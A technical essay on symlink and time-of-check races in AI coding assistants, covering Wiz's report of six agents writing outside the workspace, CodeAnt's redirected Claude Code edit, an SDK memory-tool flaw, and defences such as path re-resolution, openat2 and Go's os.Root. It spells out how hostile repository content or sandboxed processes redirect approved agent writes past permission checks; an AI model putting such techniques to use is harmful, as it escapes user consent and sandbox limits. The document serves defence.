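Wiz reported that six coding assistants could follow a symlink in a malicious repository and write outside the workspace, in several cases after a prompt that showed only the link's name. The links were planted in the repository, so the attack did not require a swap between approval and write. The vendors disagreed about whether such a write is a flaw in the agent if the user has approved it.

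AWS, Cursor and Google shipped fixes, and Google deployed its fix in May. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes the company's flaw as missing symlink validation for links that lead "outside the workspace trust boundary" and lists version 1.69.0 of its language server as the fix. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but not announced fixes when Wiz published.

Cursor's case is less clear than the list of fixes suggests. Under the same CVE number, Wiz describes a user who accepts an edit shown with a misleading path, while NVD describes a write that needed no approval. Wiz dates the fix to June 5, but The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) credits another company, Cato AI Labs, with finding the flaw and says Cursor released version 3.0 on April 2. The fix shows that Cursor considered unapproved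 writes a vulnerability, but it is weaker evidence of how Cursor views misleading prompts.

Anthropic replied to Wiz that the case "falls outside our current threat model." The user must confirm that they trust a directory before Claude Code starts there, and in this scenario the user had also approved the edit. Wiz responded that consent requires accurate information. A user who sees the name of a project file and approves a change to it has not agreed to a change in their home directory.

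In July, Anthropic added that its symlink warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before the report, as a result of an internal review. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* gives Anthropic's original reply without this addition. Anthropic's account is hard to reconcile with Wiz's, which lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected and mentions the warning only for versions from 2.1.173 onwards. The warning in 2.1.32 may not have covered the case Wiz tested, but neither company says so.

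Weng notes that vendors gave an answer similar to Anthropic's in response to research on forged approval prompts. This position has some merit when commands run without a sandbox, because a user who trusts a hostile project and runs its tests has already given it the rights of their account, and a misleading edit prompt gives it little more. With a sandbox, the edit prompt may be the only thing protecting the home directory from the project.

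Trust in a directory is also a poor basis for consent to writes outside it. AWS evidently accepts that workspace trust has limits, since its bulletin also treats as a vulnerability a flaw that let project configuration run commands automatically, even though the user first had to trust the workspace. On planted links, the informed-consent argument is the stronger one. Anthropic's current tools largely meet that argument's requirements by refusing to write to a symlink and by naming the resolved path when a linked directory higher in the path leads outside the workspace.

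### A swap after an accurate prompt

Now suppose the prompt shows Ana `/home/ana/shop/build/report.txt`, the path does lead there when the prompt appears, and the build script replaces `build` with a symlink to the archive while she reads. Anthropic's point that the user approved the edit does not apply here, because Ana approved a write to the workspace. She had no chance to refuse the write to the archive, however carefully she read the prompt.

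The argument from trust applies only partly here. If the script came with the project, Ana did trust the directory it was in. But Anthropic's sandbox is meant to contain malicious dependencies and compromised build scripts, which would make no sense if trusting a project meant accepting whatever its code does to the rest of the disk.

Wiz's complaint about the prompt does not apply either, because the prompt was accurate. The principle behind the complaint, that consent extends only to what the user was told, still applies. In Weng's terms, the description was truthful and complete, but the swap violated the last condition, that only the approved action may run. Weng's prototype enforces this condition by hashing the action and refusing any other. If the hashed action contains only the path text and the new contents, though, the hash is the same before and after the swap, and the write goes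 ahead. To detect the swap, the hash has to include the canonical path or the file's identity, read again at the time of the write.

Better prompts therefore cannot solve this problem. Wiz advises vendors to resolve symlinks before showing a prompt, warn about targets outside the workspace, and never write before the user agrees. An agent could follow all of this advice and still overwrite the report in Ana's archive.

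## Resolving the path again just before the write

An accurate prompt shows where the path led when the prompt appeared. To catch a change made while Ana was reading, the agent has to resolve the path again after she answers and compare the result with what she approved. This re-check is the simplest defence against a swap and needs only ordinary file functions. Claude Code already performs one, but a re-check cannot catch a swap made after the comparison. In 2026, researchers reported race flaws of this kind in two Anthropic products.

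### The procedure

When the agent asks for approval, it does the following:

1. It turns the requested path into an absolute path P, starting from a directory that stays fixed for the whole edit.
2. It resolves P to the canonical path C. If the file doesn't exist yet, it resolves the deepest existing directory and appends the remaining names.
3. It applies the permission rules to P and C, and shows both in any prompt.
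4. It stores P and C with the approval.

When the agent is ready to write, it continues:

5. It resolves P again in the same way, which gives C′.
6. If C′ differs from C, or if the resolution fails, it refuses the edit or asks for approval again.
7. If C′ equals C, it writes to C.

In Ana's case, C is the path of the report in the workspace and C′ is the path of the one in her archive, so the agent stops at step 6 and both reports keep their old text.

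Step 5 starts from P to check whether the requested name still leads to the approved place. If it does, the agent doesn't have to check C separately, since a canonical path contains no links at the moment resolution produces it.

Step 6 has to treat an unexpected error as a mismatch. Before version 3.0, Cursor's agent fell back on the requested path instead. A missing file is normal if it was also missing at approval, but the agent should stop if it finds a loop of links or a directory it no longer has permission to search.

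A file can change even if its path still resolves to the same place. Suppose an agent asks Ana to approve creating `notes.txt`, and another program creates an ordinary file with that name before she approves. C′ equals C, but the agent would now overwrite a file when Ana approved only creating one. Claude Code used to require the model to read an existing file before overwriting it, which might have caught this. According to *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.228*, a repost of the August 2026 release notes, newer models can now overwrite a file they haven't read in the session. To catch the change, an agent can also check the file against its recorded absence, identity or hash in step 6.

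### Refusing or asking again

A mismatch may have a harmless cause, such as a deployment that has just moved `current` to a new release. If Ana is at the keyboard, the agent can ask her again, because she may know about the deployment. But the new prompt opens another approval gap, so the agent has to store the new canonical path and repeat the procedure. A hostile process could also keep changing the path until Ana approves the edit without reading the prompt. Limiting the number of repeats prevents this.

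If nobody is there to answer a permission prompt, the agent should refuse the edit. In November 2026, Anthropic added a setting, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, that denies any tool call that would otherwise wait for a permission prompt and lets the model continue its turn. With such a setting, an agent can ask for approval whenever the paths don't match, and unattended sessions will refuse the edit automatically.

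After a refusal, the model will often propose the same edit again. The agent has to treat this as a new request and resolve the path again. If `build` still leads to the archive, the path resolves to a file outside the workspace, and the permission layer can ask Ana about the real destination.

Functions that restore files need the same protection, since they also write to stored paths. In July 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's `/rewind` command, which undoes earlier edits, so that it no longer restores or deletes files through symlinks or hard links at the paths it tracks. The command now reports how many paths it skipped. Without that count, a user might assume that every file had been restored. Anthropic's note does not mention links in the directories above the tracked paths.

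The gap between approval and action can cause damage even without a symlink. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a fix in version 2.1.335 for the prompt Claude Code shows when a user leaves a worktree. The prompt could appear when there was no work to lose, and if the user then chose Remove, Claude Code deleted files or commits made while the prompt was open. Checking the worktree again after the user answers would catch such a change, just as resolving the path again catches a symlink swap.

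### The interval after the comparison

In Ana's example, 130.1 seconds pass between the permission check and the write. A re-check at 10:02:10.05 covers more than 99.9% of that time, leaving only the write gap, the last 0.05 seconds.

The write gap is somewhat longer than it looks in the agent's code. Resolving a path takes several steps, and `build` can change after the resolver has followed it but before the resolver has finished with `report.txt`. The function then returns the approved path, although the original path no longer leads there. The operating system can also pause the agent between the comparison and the write to let other processes run, so there may be a delay even if the two are on adjacent lines.

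Writing to C instead of P removes some of the remaining risk. In the earlier example, `current` links to `releases/41` and Ana approves an edit to `current/config.json`. P contains a link that is supposed to change, while C goes directly through `releases/41`. The table shows what happens if `current` moves to release 42, or if a symlink to another location replaces the ordinary directory `releases`.

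| Change | Re-check, then write to P | Re-check, then write to C | Write to C without a re-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `current` moves before the re-check | Agent stops | Agent stops | Write reaches release 41, as approved |
| A symlink replaces `releases` before the re-check | Agent stops | Agent stops | Write goes elsewhere |
| `current` moves after the re-check | Write reaches release 42 | Write reaches release 41, as approved | Write reaches release 41, as approved |
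| A symlink replaces `releases` after the re-check | Write goes elsewhere | Write goes elsewhere | Write goes elsewhere |

Using C therefore protects against changes to links that were already in the requested path. It doesn't protect against new links in C itself.

### Checking one path and using another

A program can also resolve a path correctly, approve the result, and then use the original path anyway. Anthropic's Python SDK, a library for applications that use Claude, had this flaw in its memory tool, which lets the model keep files in a designated directory. The tool has a synchronous version, which makes the program wait for each file operation, and an asynchronous version, which lets the program do other work in the meantime.

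According to GCVE's *CWE-367 Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, the asynchronous version confirmed that a path from the model resolved to a location inside the memory directory, but then returned the unresolved path for the file operations that followed. In outline, the defect looked like this:

```
resolved = resolve(path)
stop unless resolved is inside memory_directory
return path          # the caller needs resolved
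```

After the check, someone who could write to the memory directory could point a symlink elsewhere and make the tool read or write outside that directory. This flaw, CVE-2026-34452, affected versions from 0.86.0 until Anthropic fixed it in 0.87.0. The tool's synchronous interface was not affected.

Ordinary tests don't catch this mistake because the original path and the resolved path lead to the same file as long as no link changes. Reviewers can also miss it if they read the check without following the value it returns. One way to prevent the mistake is to have the checking function return a type that no other function can create, and to have the write function accept only that type. Passing the original string to the write function then causes an error before the program runs, or at the latest when it makes the call.

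Returning the resolved path would fix the case in GCVE's description, where an existing link changes its target. It would not stop someone from replacing an ordinary directory in the resolved path, as in the last row of the table. GCVE's description doesn't explain how version 0.87.0 fixed the flaw, so it doesn't show whether the fix covers both cases.

The flaw scores 5.8 (medium) under CVSS 4.0. The attacker needs local access and some existing rights. The score rates the possible loss of confidentiality as high but the damage to files as low. CISA recorded no exploitation on April 3, three days after publication. GCVE's *GHSA-W828-4QHX-VXX3* (2026), a copy of the GitHub advisory, credits an outside researcher with the report. MITRE's *Claude SDK for Python* (2026) labels the flaw CWE-367 (time-of-check to time-of-use race) and CWE-59 (link following), so this is one of the cases where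 the classification identifies a race.

### A second check in Claude Code

A re-check protects only the operation directly after it, and writing a file often takes several. An agent may have to create missing directories, put the new text in a temporary file and rename that file over the old one. The kernel resolves the path again for each operation that takes one, so a check made before the first operation is no longer recent when the last one runs.

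Jha's *Breaking the Workspace Boundary* reports a flaw of this kind that researchers at CodeAnt AI found in Claude Code 2.1.217 for macOS. The Edit tool checked the path a second time but then performed other file operations before the write, which gave a sandboxed process time to redirect the write outside the workspace.

The researchers ran comparisons to rule out other explanations. Claude Code denied a direct request to edit the outside file, and the macOS sandbox blocked the process from writing to it. The outside file also stayed the same when the path didn't change. It was altered only when the path changed and Claude Code's own writer made the edit, and Claude Code logged no permission denial. The permission rules and the sandbox each worked as intended, so the flaw lay in the order of the check and the write. Jha found the same order in the Write tool's code but tested only Edit.

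Anthropic rated the flaw high, with a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.7. It first asked the researchers to show that ordinary work on a project could lead to the flaw, and confirmed the behaviour on July 24, two days after receiving the report. Anthropic had argued to Wiz that the user had trusted the directory and approved the edit. Its acceptance of this report suggests that it doesn't apply that argument to a write redirected after the check.

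Code execution was possible only if another program, such as a development tool that reloads changed source files, loaded the overwritten file. For that reason, Jha did not claim that the flaw was critical.

When Jha published the finding, Anthropic had not publicly confirmed a fix, and the release notes for several versions don't mention one:

- *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.217*, a repost of the notes for the version the researchers tested, lists a fix for a different path flaw. Background sessions had not resolved working directories that were symlinks, which could let them leave their workspace.
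- Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (2026) describes four permission and sandbox fixes, all for other flaws. One concerned commands that hid part of their text from the approval prompt.
- The notes for 2.1.228, from August, and for 2.1.335, which Releasebot first listed in December, include bug fixes but none for this flaw.

This is weak evidence that the flaw still exists. Anthropic may have fixed it in a release in between without saying so. It describes several of its August releases only as "Bug fixes and reliability improvements." On August 13 it also announced a stronger filesystem sandbox to prevent a bypass of protected paths, but that change was for Linux. A user who needs to know whether a particular version is safe would have to ask Anthropic or test it.

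Until Anthropic confirms a fix, Jha recommends approving each edit by hand when working with untrusted code, instead of using acceptEdits mode. This lets the user question an edit that seems unnecessary, but it doesn't shorten the write gap, and the path in the prompt would be correct when the user read it. Running untrusted projects where there are no other files to damage is a stronger precaution, because it doesn't depend on the user noticing anything.

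The October 30 setting that makes the editing tools refuse paths outside the working directories may not help either. If Claude Code applies it when it checks the path, a swap after the check also gets past it. Anthropic does not specify in its release note when Claude Code applies the setting.

### Small chances over many writes

Even if a swap rarely succeeds in the short gap between resolving the path and writing the file, the risk grows with the number of writes. Let q be the chance that a hostile process redirects any one write. The chance that it fails on all n independent writes is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that it redirects at least one is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

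An attack that succeeds on one write in 1,000 (q = 0.001) has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in n = 1,000 writes (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The chance reaches 50% after 693 writes.

| Chance per write (q) | 100 writes | 1,000 writes | 10,000 writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the risk over 1,000 writes to about 1%, q has to be about 0.00001, a hundred times smaller than in the first row. If swaps came at random moments, the agent could achieve this by making the write gap a hundred times shorter. That is difficult once the gap is only a few system calls long, because the operating system may pause the program between any two of them.

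The number of writes should include only those that a hostile process can affect, since an agent may edit hundreds of files in directories that the process never touches. These writes can happen on different computers. If a popular package contains hostile code and 1,000 developers each make one edit that the code can affect, each developer has a one in a thousand chance of losing a file, but the chance that at least one of them does is again 63%.

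The formula also assumes that q stays the same and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. Both assumptions suit accidents better than an attacker, who can choose when to act and improve after a failure. The CodeAnt researchers reproduced the redirected write in three consecutive runs. Three successes in a row would have a one-in-a-billion chance if q were 0.001, and only about a 5% chance if q were 0.37. The runs don't give a success rate for real projects, because they took place in a test environment with a scripted stand-in for the model, and Jha doesn't report how many attempts came before them. They do show that a redirected write is not always unlikely when an agent re-checks the path.

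### Repeating the check

Adding more re-checks does not reduce the risk that one leaves. Ten checks before the write protect no better than the last one alone, because a single swap after the tenth gets past all ten.

Checking the path after the write has other problems. A 1994 post on Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, warns that a check by name after opening a file can mislead, because the symlink "may have been switched back" by then. The agent would see the approved path even though it had written somewhere else. If the check does find a mismatch, the overwritten file's old contents may already be gone. The post similarly notes that a program can delete a file it created in the wrong place, but the damage may already be done. It also concludes that examining every directory along the path would probably add another race for each directory.

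A better version of the idea repeats both the check and the opening of the file. In *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Dean and Hu (2004) studied the classic setuid race, in which another process changes the path between a program's `access()` check and its opening of the file. They proved that no portable solution can remove this race with certainty unless the system-call interface changes, so they proposed a probabilistic defence. The program checks and opens the path several times and continues only if it reaches the same file each time. An attacker has to switch the path back and forth at the right moments throughout the sequence.

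This approach is appealing because the attacker has to win several races. In the simplest case, the races are independent and the attacker wins each with probability p, so the chance of winning all k is pᵏ. If p is 0.01, three races reduce the chance to one in a million. Each additional race would require only a few extra system calls from the defending program.

In a reply also called *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) described an attack that defeats Dean and Hu's defence with very high probability. They also broke a stronger version that used randomization, and concluded that privileged Unix programs must never use `access()`.

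Multiplying the chances of winning each race works only if each race is hard to win and the outcomes are independent. If an attack nearly always succeeds, at least one of these conditions has failed. A process that can reliably win one race can use the same method in the next, so adding more races does little to protect the program. The success rate in a test with random timing is therefore a poor guide to the success rate of someone who can influence the timing.

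A local attacker can start a setuid program repeatedly, whereas a coding agent writes only when the model proposes an edit. But a hostile process in the workspace may have hours to wait for that edit, and it controls many of the directories in the path. The CodeAnt finding suggests that an attacker can succeed under these conditions. Agent developers therefore shouldn't assume that a short write gap will make most swaps fail.

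In *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* (2008), Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues proposed another defence that works without changes to the operating system. Their program resolves the path itself, one component at a time, and repeats its checks at each component. They reported that it withstood the 2005 attack and also a hypothetical attacker who always knew what the program was doing and could time every change perfectly. Repeated checking can therefore be much stronger than Dean and Hu's version if its design assumes an attacker with good timing. The repeated checks also make the writer considerably more complicated than the seven steps above. An agent that handles each directory separately anyway can keep a handle to each one it has checked and open the next name from there, which avoids looking up the earlier part of the path again.

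## Writing through open handles instead of path names

A re-check misses a swap made after the comparison because the write looks up the path again. An open handle avoids that second lookup, since a program can use it to read the file's device and inode numbers, examine its contents, shorten it and write to it.

The agent opens the file first, rather than checking the path first as in the re-check. It then checks what it has opened and writes through the same handle. If it has opened the wrong file, it closes the handle and leaves the file unchanged.

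Directory handles work the same way. Unix systems have calls that take a directory handle and a name: `openat` opens a file in that directory, `mkdirat` creates a directory there, and `renameat` renames an entry. If the agent holds a handle on `build` and calls `openat` with the name `report.txt`, the kernel looks in the directory the agent opened, even if another process has since renamed it `build-old`.

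### From the workspace root to the final rename

The procedure starts from the approval record described earlier, which holds the canonical path, the device and inode numbers of the file and its parent directory, and a hash of the old text.

1. When the session starts, before any of the project's code runs, the agent opens the workspace root and keeps the handle.
2. After an approval, it splits the canonical path below the root into single names. It rejects empty names and `..`, which a canonical path never contains.
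3. It opens the first directory relative to the root handle, the second relative to the first, and so on, refusing a symlink each time.
4. If a directory is missing and was also missing at approval, the agent creates it relative to the last handle and then opens it as in step 3.
5. It compares the parent directory's device and inode numbers with the record. If the target exists, the agent opens it relative to the parent handle and checks its identity and contents.
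6. It creates a temporary file with an unpredictable name in the same directory, again through the parent handle, and writes the new text there.
7. It renames the temporary file to the target's name, using the parent handle for both names.

In Ana's case, `build` is a symlink by the time she approves the edit, so the agent gets an error at step 3 and stops, leaving the report in her archive intact. If the script had made the swap after step 3, the agent would already have had an open handle to the original directory and would have written the new text into `build-old`, which also leaves the report intact.

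Step 4 has to create the directory and open it in separate calls, because `mkdirat` doesn't return a handle. Another process can replace the directory between the two calls. The agent refuses a symlink there but would accept an ordinary directory, since it has no earlier inode number to compare. A sandboxed process can only substitute a directory it has permission to move, so it can't substitute a protected one from Ana's home directory.

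The rename in step 7 replaces the old file in a single operation, so other programs read either the old text or the new text, never a mix. But if Ana approved creating a file, an ordinary rename could overwrite one that appeared in the meantime. Linux and macOS have variants of rename that fail if the name already exists.

The agent should also mark its handles so that the kernel closes them when the agent starts another program. A sandboxed command that inherited a directory handle might be able to use it to open files that the sandbox would otherwise block.

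### Details that decide whether the write is safe

On Unix, the flag `O_NOFOLLOW` makes an open fail if the final component of the path is a symlink. It would not have protected the report in the archive, because the link was at `build`, an earlier component. Step 3 avoids this problem by opening one name at a time, so each directory is the final component of its own open. Sarai points out in *Securing Path Resolution* that sanitising the path first is no substitute, because an ancestor directory can still be replaced with a link during resolution.

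The Go programming language's `os.Root` type, which keeps file operations inside one directory, opens directories on Unix in much the same way as step 3. It relied on `O_NOFOLLOW` to avoid following a symlink at `f` when opening `f/`. Go's developers explain in their note on the fix that the trailing slash makes the kernel follow the link despite the flag, so an operation could leave the root through a link to an outside directory. The fixed code strips trailing slashes at the start of an operation and never puts them back on a component. According to Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026), published on July 7, the fix is in versions 1.25.12 and 1.26.5. An agent that splits paths itself also needs to keep trailing slashes off the components it opens.

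The agent needs to create the temporary file in exclusive mode, which fails if the name already exists, even as a symlink to a missing file. Otherwise, a process that guessed the name could put a symlink there first, and the agent would write Ana's text to the link's target.

An agent that overwrites a file in place should check that it has opened the right file before emptying it. Programs usually open a file for overwriting with the flag `O_TRUNC`, which deletes the old contents during the open, before the program has a handle to check. If the path led to the wrong file, that file is already empty by the time the agent can detect the mistake. The convenience function `WriteFile` in the source code of `os.Root` opens files this way (Go, 2024). To check first, a program has to open the file without truncating it, compare the numbers, and then truncate it through the handle.

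For an existing file, the agent compares the open handle's device and inode numbers with the numbers it recorded and stops before writing if they differ. When the agent replaces the file by renaming, the parent directory's numbers matter more, since the rename happens there. If the agent didn't check them, an ordinary directory that had replaced `build` would pass every symlink check.

Protecting against hard links requires the identity check or the rename. In the proposal that led to `os.Root` (neild, 2024, *os*), even a flag that forbids symlinks anywhere in a path does not cover hard links. The identity check catches a hard link put in place after approval because its inode number differs from the one the agent recorded. A hard link planted before approval passes the check, and an in-place write would then change the file under all its names. A rename avoids this because the new file takes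 over one name and the others keep the old text.

Real directories can also move while the agent has them open. If the agent holds a handle on `build` and a deployment script with Ana's full rights moves that directory to `/srv/www`, the agent's write goes to the live website, even though the handle still refers to the directory Ana approved. Just before the rename, the agent can open `build` again from the workspace root and check that its device and inode numbers match the handle's. The agent would still miss a move made after that check. A sandboxed process can't use such a move to reach a forbidden place, because moving a directory requires write permission at the destination.

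Handles don't stop other programs from changing the file itself. If Ana's editor saves a new version of the report between the agent's hash check and the rename, the agent overwrites her change. A process with write access to the directory could also swap the temporary file just before the rename, which would put the wrong contents, or a symlink, at the approved name. That process could have changed the report anyway, and the agent's own text still doesn't leave the directory.

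### Restricting the whole lookup with openat2

Linux can do step 3 in one call. `openat2` opens a path relative to a directory handle and lets the program restrict how the kernel resolves every component. Its manual page, *openat2(2)*, describes several restrictions, of which two matter most for an agent:

- `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` makes the call fail if the kernel meets a symlink anywhere in the path.
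- `RESOLVE_BENEATH` makes it fail if any part of the resolution leaves the starting directory. It allows relative symlinks that stay inside but rejects every absolute one.

These checks leave no gap because the kernel applies them during the lookup that opens the file. If `build` is a link when the kernel reaches it, the call fails. If the script replaces `build` after the kernel has resolved it, the lookup continues in the original directory.

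A path with `..` is harder to confine because another process can move a directory during the lookup and change where `..` leads. With `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the kernel returns an error if it cannot rule out an escape, and the program can retry. An agent that opens canonical paths doesn't have this problem.

The agent can get its parent handle from a single `openat2` call on `build`. It still needs `mkdirat` to create missing directories and `renameat` for the final rename, and neither accepts `openat2`'s restrictions on path resolution. It should therefore pass these calls only single names relative to a handle it has already checked.

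Linux developers added `openat2` because `openat` couldn't take security flags safely. *Restricting path name lookup with openat2()* (Corbet, 2019) explains that `openat` ignores flags it doesn't know, so a program could request a restricted lookup on an older kernel, get no error and have no protection. `openat2` rejects unknown flags. On kernels before version 5.6, the `openat2` call fails, and the agent should open the directories one at a time instead. An ordinary open of the full path would be an unsafe fallback, like the one in Cursor's agent.

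Building this into a kernel doesn't guarantee that it works. FreeBSD had a similar flag, `O_BENEATH`, before Linux did, but the Linux manual says a well-known bug made it effectively insecure. FreeBSD 13 introduced a replacement modelled on the Linux version.

### The Docker flaw that handles could have prevented

Docker runs programs in containers, which have their own view of the filesystem. The command `docker cp` copies files between a container and the host through a Docker service that has root privileges on the host. A process in the container can rearrange the directories that the service is about to use. Similarly, a sandboxed command can rearrange directories that a more privileged host-side writer is about to use.

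Red Hat's record of the flaw, *CVE-2018-15664 docker* (Pardo, 2019), traces it to a function that resolved a path and returned one guaranteed to be inside the container at the time of the call. Docker then used the returned path by name. If a process in the container changed a component of the path before Docker used it, Docker could read or write files anywhere on the host. When a Red Hat engineer tested the flaw, about 1% of attempts to read files succeeded, but repeated attempts make success more likely, as they do with coding agents.

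Until a fix was available, Red Hat advised stopping the container before using `docker cp`, so that no process inside it could change the path. An agent could similarly suspend its sandboxed commands during each write, but it would have to find every process they had started.

When Docker unpacks files into a container, it uses `chroot`, a Unix call that changes where a process's paths begin, so that even an absolute symlink can't lead out of the chosen directory. Before the repair, Docker used the destination directory as the new root, but an attacker controlled that directory, according to *Pass root to chroot to for chroot Untar* (Goff, 2019). The repair uses the container's root instead, which the attacker does not control.

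The starting directory matters just as much for handles. `os.Root`, for example, follows symlinks in the name of the directory it opens as its root. If an agent opened `/home/ana/shop/build` as the root for each edit, the build script could first replace `build` with a link to Ana's archive, and the agent would then write inside the archive. Opening the workspace root once, before untrusted code runs, avoids this.

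Changing a process's root normally requires administrator rights, which a coding agent shouldn't have. `openat2` can apply a similar restriction to a single open without those rights. In *open*, the message proposing the call, Sarai (2019) listed the Docker flaw among those this restriction could have mitigated.

### Opening the approved path with links forbidden

An agent can support projects that depend on symlinks by following links once, before asking for approval, and forbidding them when it opens the file. In the earlier deployment example, the requested path is `current/config.json`, and `current` links to `releases/41`. The agent resolves the path, shows Ana `releases/41/config.json`, and after she approves, opens that canonical path with `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS`. The open fails if any part of the path has since become a symlink, and the agent can then refuse the edit or ask again.

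The agent can still resolve the requested path again and tell Ana if `current` has moved, but the safety of the write no longer depends on that check.

If Ana approves a file outside the workspace, the agent can open the file's canonical path starting from the filesystem root, while still refusing to follow symlinks. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` would reject that path if the lookup started at the workspace root.

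The table compares four ways to open `build/report.txt` for an in-place write after a change to the path. In the last column, the agent also compares the device and inode numbers of the parent directory and the file.

| Change after approval | Full path with `O_NOFOLLOW` | `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Canonical path, links forbidden | Canonical path, links forbidden, identity checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
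| `report.txt` becomes a link to the archive | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| `build` becomes a link to the archive | Writes to the archive | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| `build` becomes a relative link to another workspace directory | Writes there | Writes there | Stops | Stops |
| Another ordinary directory takes the name `build` | Writes there | Writes there | Writes there | Stops |
| `report.txt` becomes a hard link to another file | Changes that file | Changes that file | Changes that file | Stops |

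In the third row, the write could reach a Git hook or an editor setting without leaving the workspace.

An agent can open the parent directory before the prompt or after the approval. If it keeps the handle open during the prompt and writes through it, a swap causes no error and the text goes into the original directory, which may have a new name. If it opens the directory after the approval, a symlink produces an error that the agent can report to Ana. The agent can also do both, and holding the old handle prevents the reuse of inode numbers described earlier.

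### Linux, macOS and Windows

The same method works on all three systems, but the calls differ. The Linux column in the table follows the kernel's manual. The other two columns draw mainly on neild's proposal and on *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025), which explains how Go implements `os.Root` on each system.

| Task | Linux | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a name relative to a directory handle | `openat` or `openat2` | `openat` | `NtCreateFile` with a `RootDirectory` |
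| Refuse a link at the final component | `O_NOFOLLOW` | `O_NOFOLLOW` | Open the link itself, then reject it |
| Refuse links at every component | `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS`, from Linux 5.6 | `O_NOFOLLOW_ANY` | Open and check one component at a time |
| Allow links that stay inside a directory | `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, from Linux 5.6 | Resolve one component at a time | Resolve one component at a time |
| Another process renames the open root directory | The handle stays with the directory | The handle stays with the directory | Windows blocks the rename while `os.Root` has it open |

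On Windows, an agent also has to consider junctions, which are directory links distinct from symlinks. Neild's proposed flag against symlinks did not cover them. A participant in the proposal's discussion pointed out that Windows has no direct counterpart to the Unix call for deleting a name relative to a directory handle. To remove a leftover temporary file, the program has to open the file and mark it for deletion through the resulting handle.

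The link restrictions in the table don't stop a lookup from crossing a mount point, where another filesystem or directory appears in the tree. Linux has a separate option to block that. Neil excludes mounts from what `os.Root` defends against because creating one takes administrator rights. That is reasonable for a coding agent too, since a process that can change mounts for the whole machine can reach Ana's files without the agent.

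### What the programming language provides

Go's standard library has the most complete support. The first version of `os.Root`, in Go 1.24, couldn't rename files. *Package os* now lists methods for renaming files and creating directories, so an agent can create a temporary file and move it into place without leaving the root.

`os.Root` follows symlinks that stay inside the root, so on its own it behaves as shown in the `RESOLVE_BENEATH` column above. To refuse those links, an agent can look up each directory name without following links, open the directory as a new `Root`, and compare the identity of the opened directory with that of the one it looked up. If they match, the agent has opened the ordinary directory it looked up, even if the name now points to something else. The agent then uses the last `Root` as its parent handle.

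Two other flaws that Go fixed in 2026 came from single operations that didn't stay with the handle:

- When a program listed a directory, `os.Root` fetched details of each file by path name. Mui (2026), in *[go] os*, describes how the lookup could leave the root if another process replaced the directory with a symlink. Go (2026) limits the impact to file metadata, with no reading or writing of contents.
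- On Linux, the function for changing a file's permissions could act on a file outside the root if a symlink replaced its target during the operation. According to OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026), Go had asked the kernel not to follow links, but the system call silently ignored that flag.

When an agent copies the old file's permissions to the temporary file, it should set them through the temporary file's open handle. Setting them by path name would bring back a lookup that the rest of the procedure avoids.

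Rust programs can use the `cap-std` library, in which a `Dir` object represents an open directory. File operations take paths relative to that directory. Like `os.Root`, `cap-std` allows links that stay inside the directory. A participant in freddyb's discussion thread *Traversal-resistant file APIs* called it the most popular Rust package of this kind and added that Linux-only programs can call `openat2` directly. Sarai's library `libpathrs` also resolves paths within a chosen root. Its Go interface, documented in *pathrs 0.2.4*, returns a handle rather than another path, so the caller can't accidentally check one path and open a different one. *Should functions to safely handle paths, as in libpathrs, be in std?*, a message to Go's developers, objects that the library supports only Linux, although symlink flaws occur on other systems too.

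Node.js, which runs many coding agents written in JavaScript or TypeScript, is the most limited of the three. According to Neil, its file functions do not include the `openat` family. When a Go program runs on Node.js, `os.Root` has to check and open files by name, which makes it vulnerable to races.

A Node.js agent can protect edits to existing files even without `openat`. It opens the file for reading and writing without truncating it, gets the device and inode numbers from the handle, and compares them with the approval record. If they match, it truncates the file and writes through the same handle. They won't match if a swapped ancestor directory led to a different file. The agent should request the numbers as big integers, because an ordinary JavaScript number can't represent every inode number exactly.

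The limitation matters when an agent creates a file or replaces one by renaming. A new file has no earlier inode number to compare, and Node.js's rename function looks up both of its paths from the beginning. On Linux, an agent can imitate the missing calls by referring to an open directory through a path under `/proc/self/fd`. macOS has no `/proc`, so an agent that supports several systems needs a native extension, or a small helper program in a language such as Go or Rust that carries out the writes.

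### The costs of writing this way

Legitimate symlinks are the most likely cause of problems. The package manager pnpm fills a project's `node_modules` directory with them, and a monorepo (a repository with several related packages) often links its packages to one another. Suppose `node_modules/@shop/ui` links to `packages/ui`, and the model generates an edit to a stylesheet using the first path. An agent that forbids links in the requested path rejects this ordinary edit. If the agent resolves the path first, the approval prompt shows the file in `packages/ui` and the write succeeds. Resolving first also helps with absolute links, which `os.Root` and `RESOLVE_BENEATH` reject even if they lead back into the workspace.

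The Linux manual warns that forbidding symlinks or mount crossings everywhere can break programs that used to work. A reader of Corbet's article was especially worried about the option that refuses to cross mount points, because containers have made mounts common. Many developers work in a container with the project mounted from the host, and an agent that refused to cross mounts might not reach the source code.

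Comparing the parent directory's identity adds some false alarms of its own, for example when a clean build has recreated `build`.

Replacing a file also loses the old file's metadata, because the new file starts with its own owner, permissions, access-control lists and extended attributes. The agent can copy most of these, but it usually can't change the owner to another user. If it doesn't copy the executable permission, a script or Git hook stops running. Other hard links still point to the old file, and a container that has that one file mounted may keep showing the old version. The agent also can't replace a file in a directory where it lacks permission to create entries, even if it can write to the file itself.

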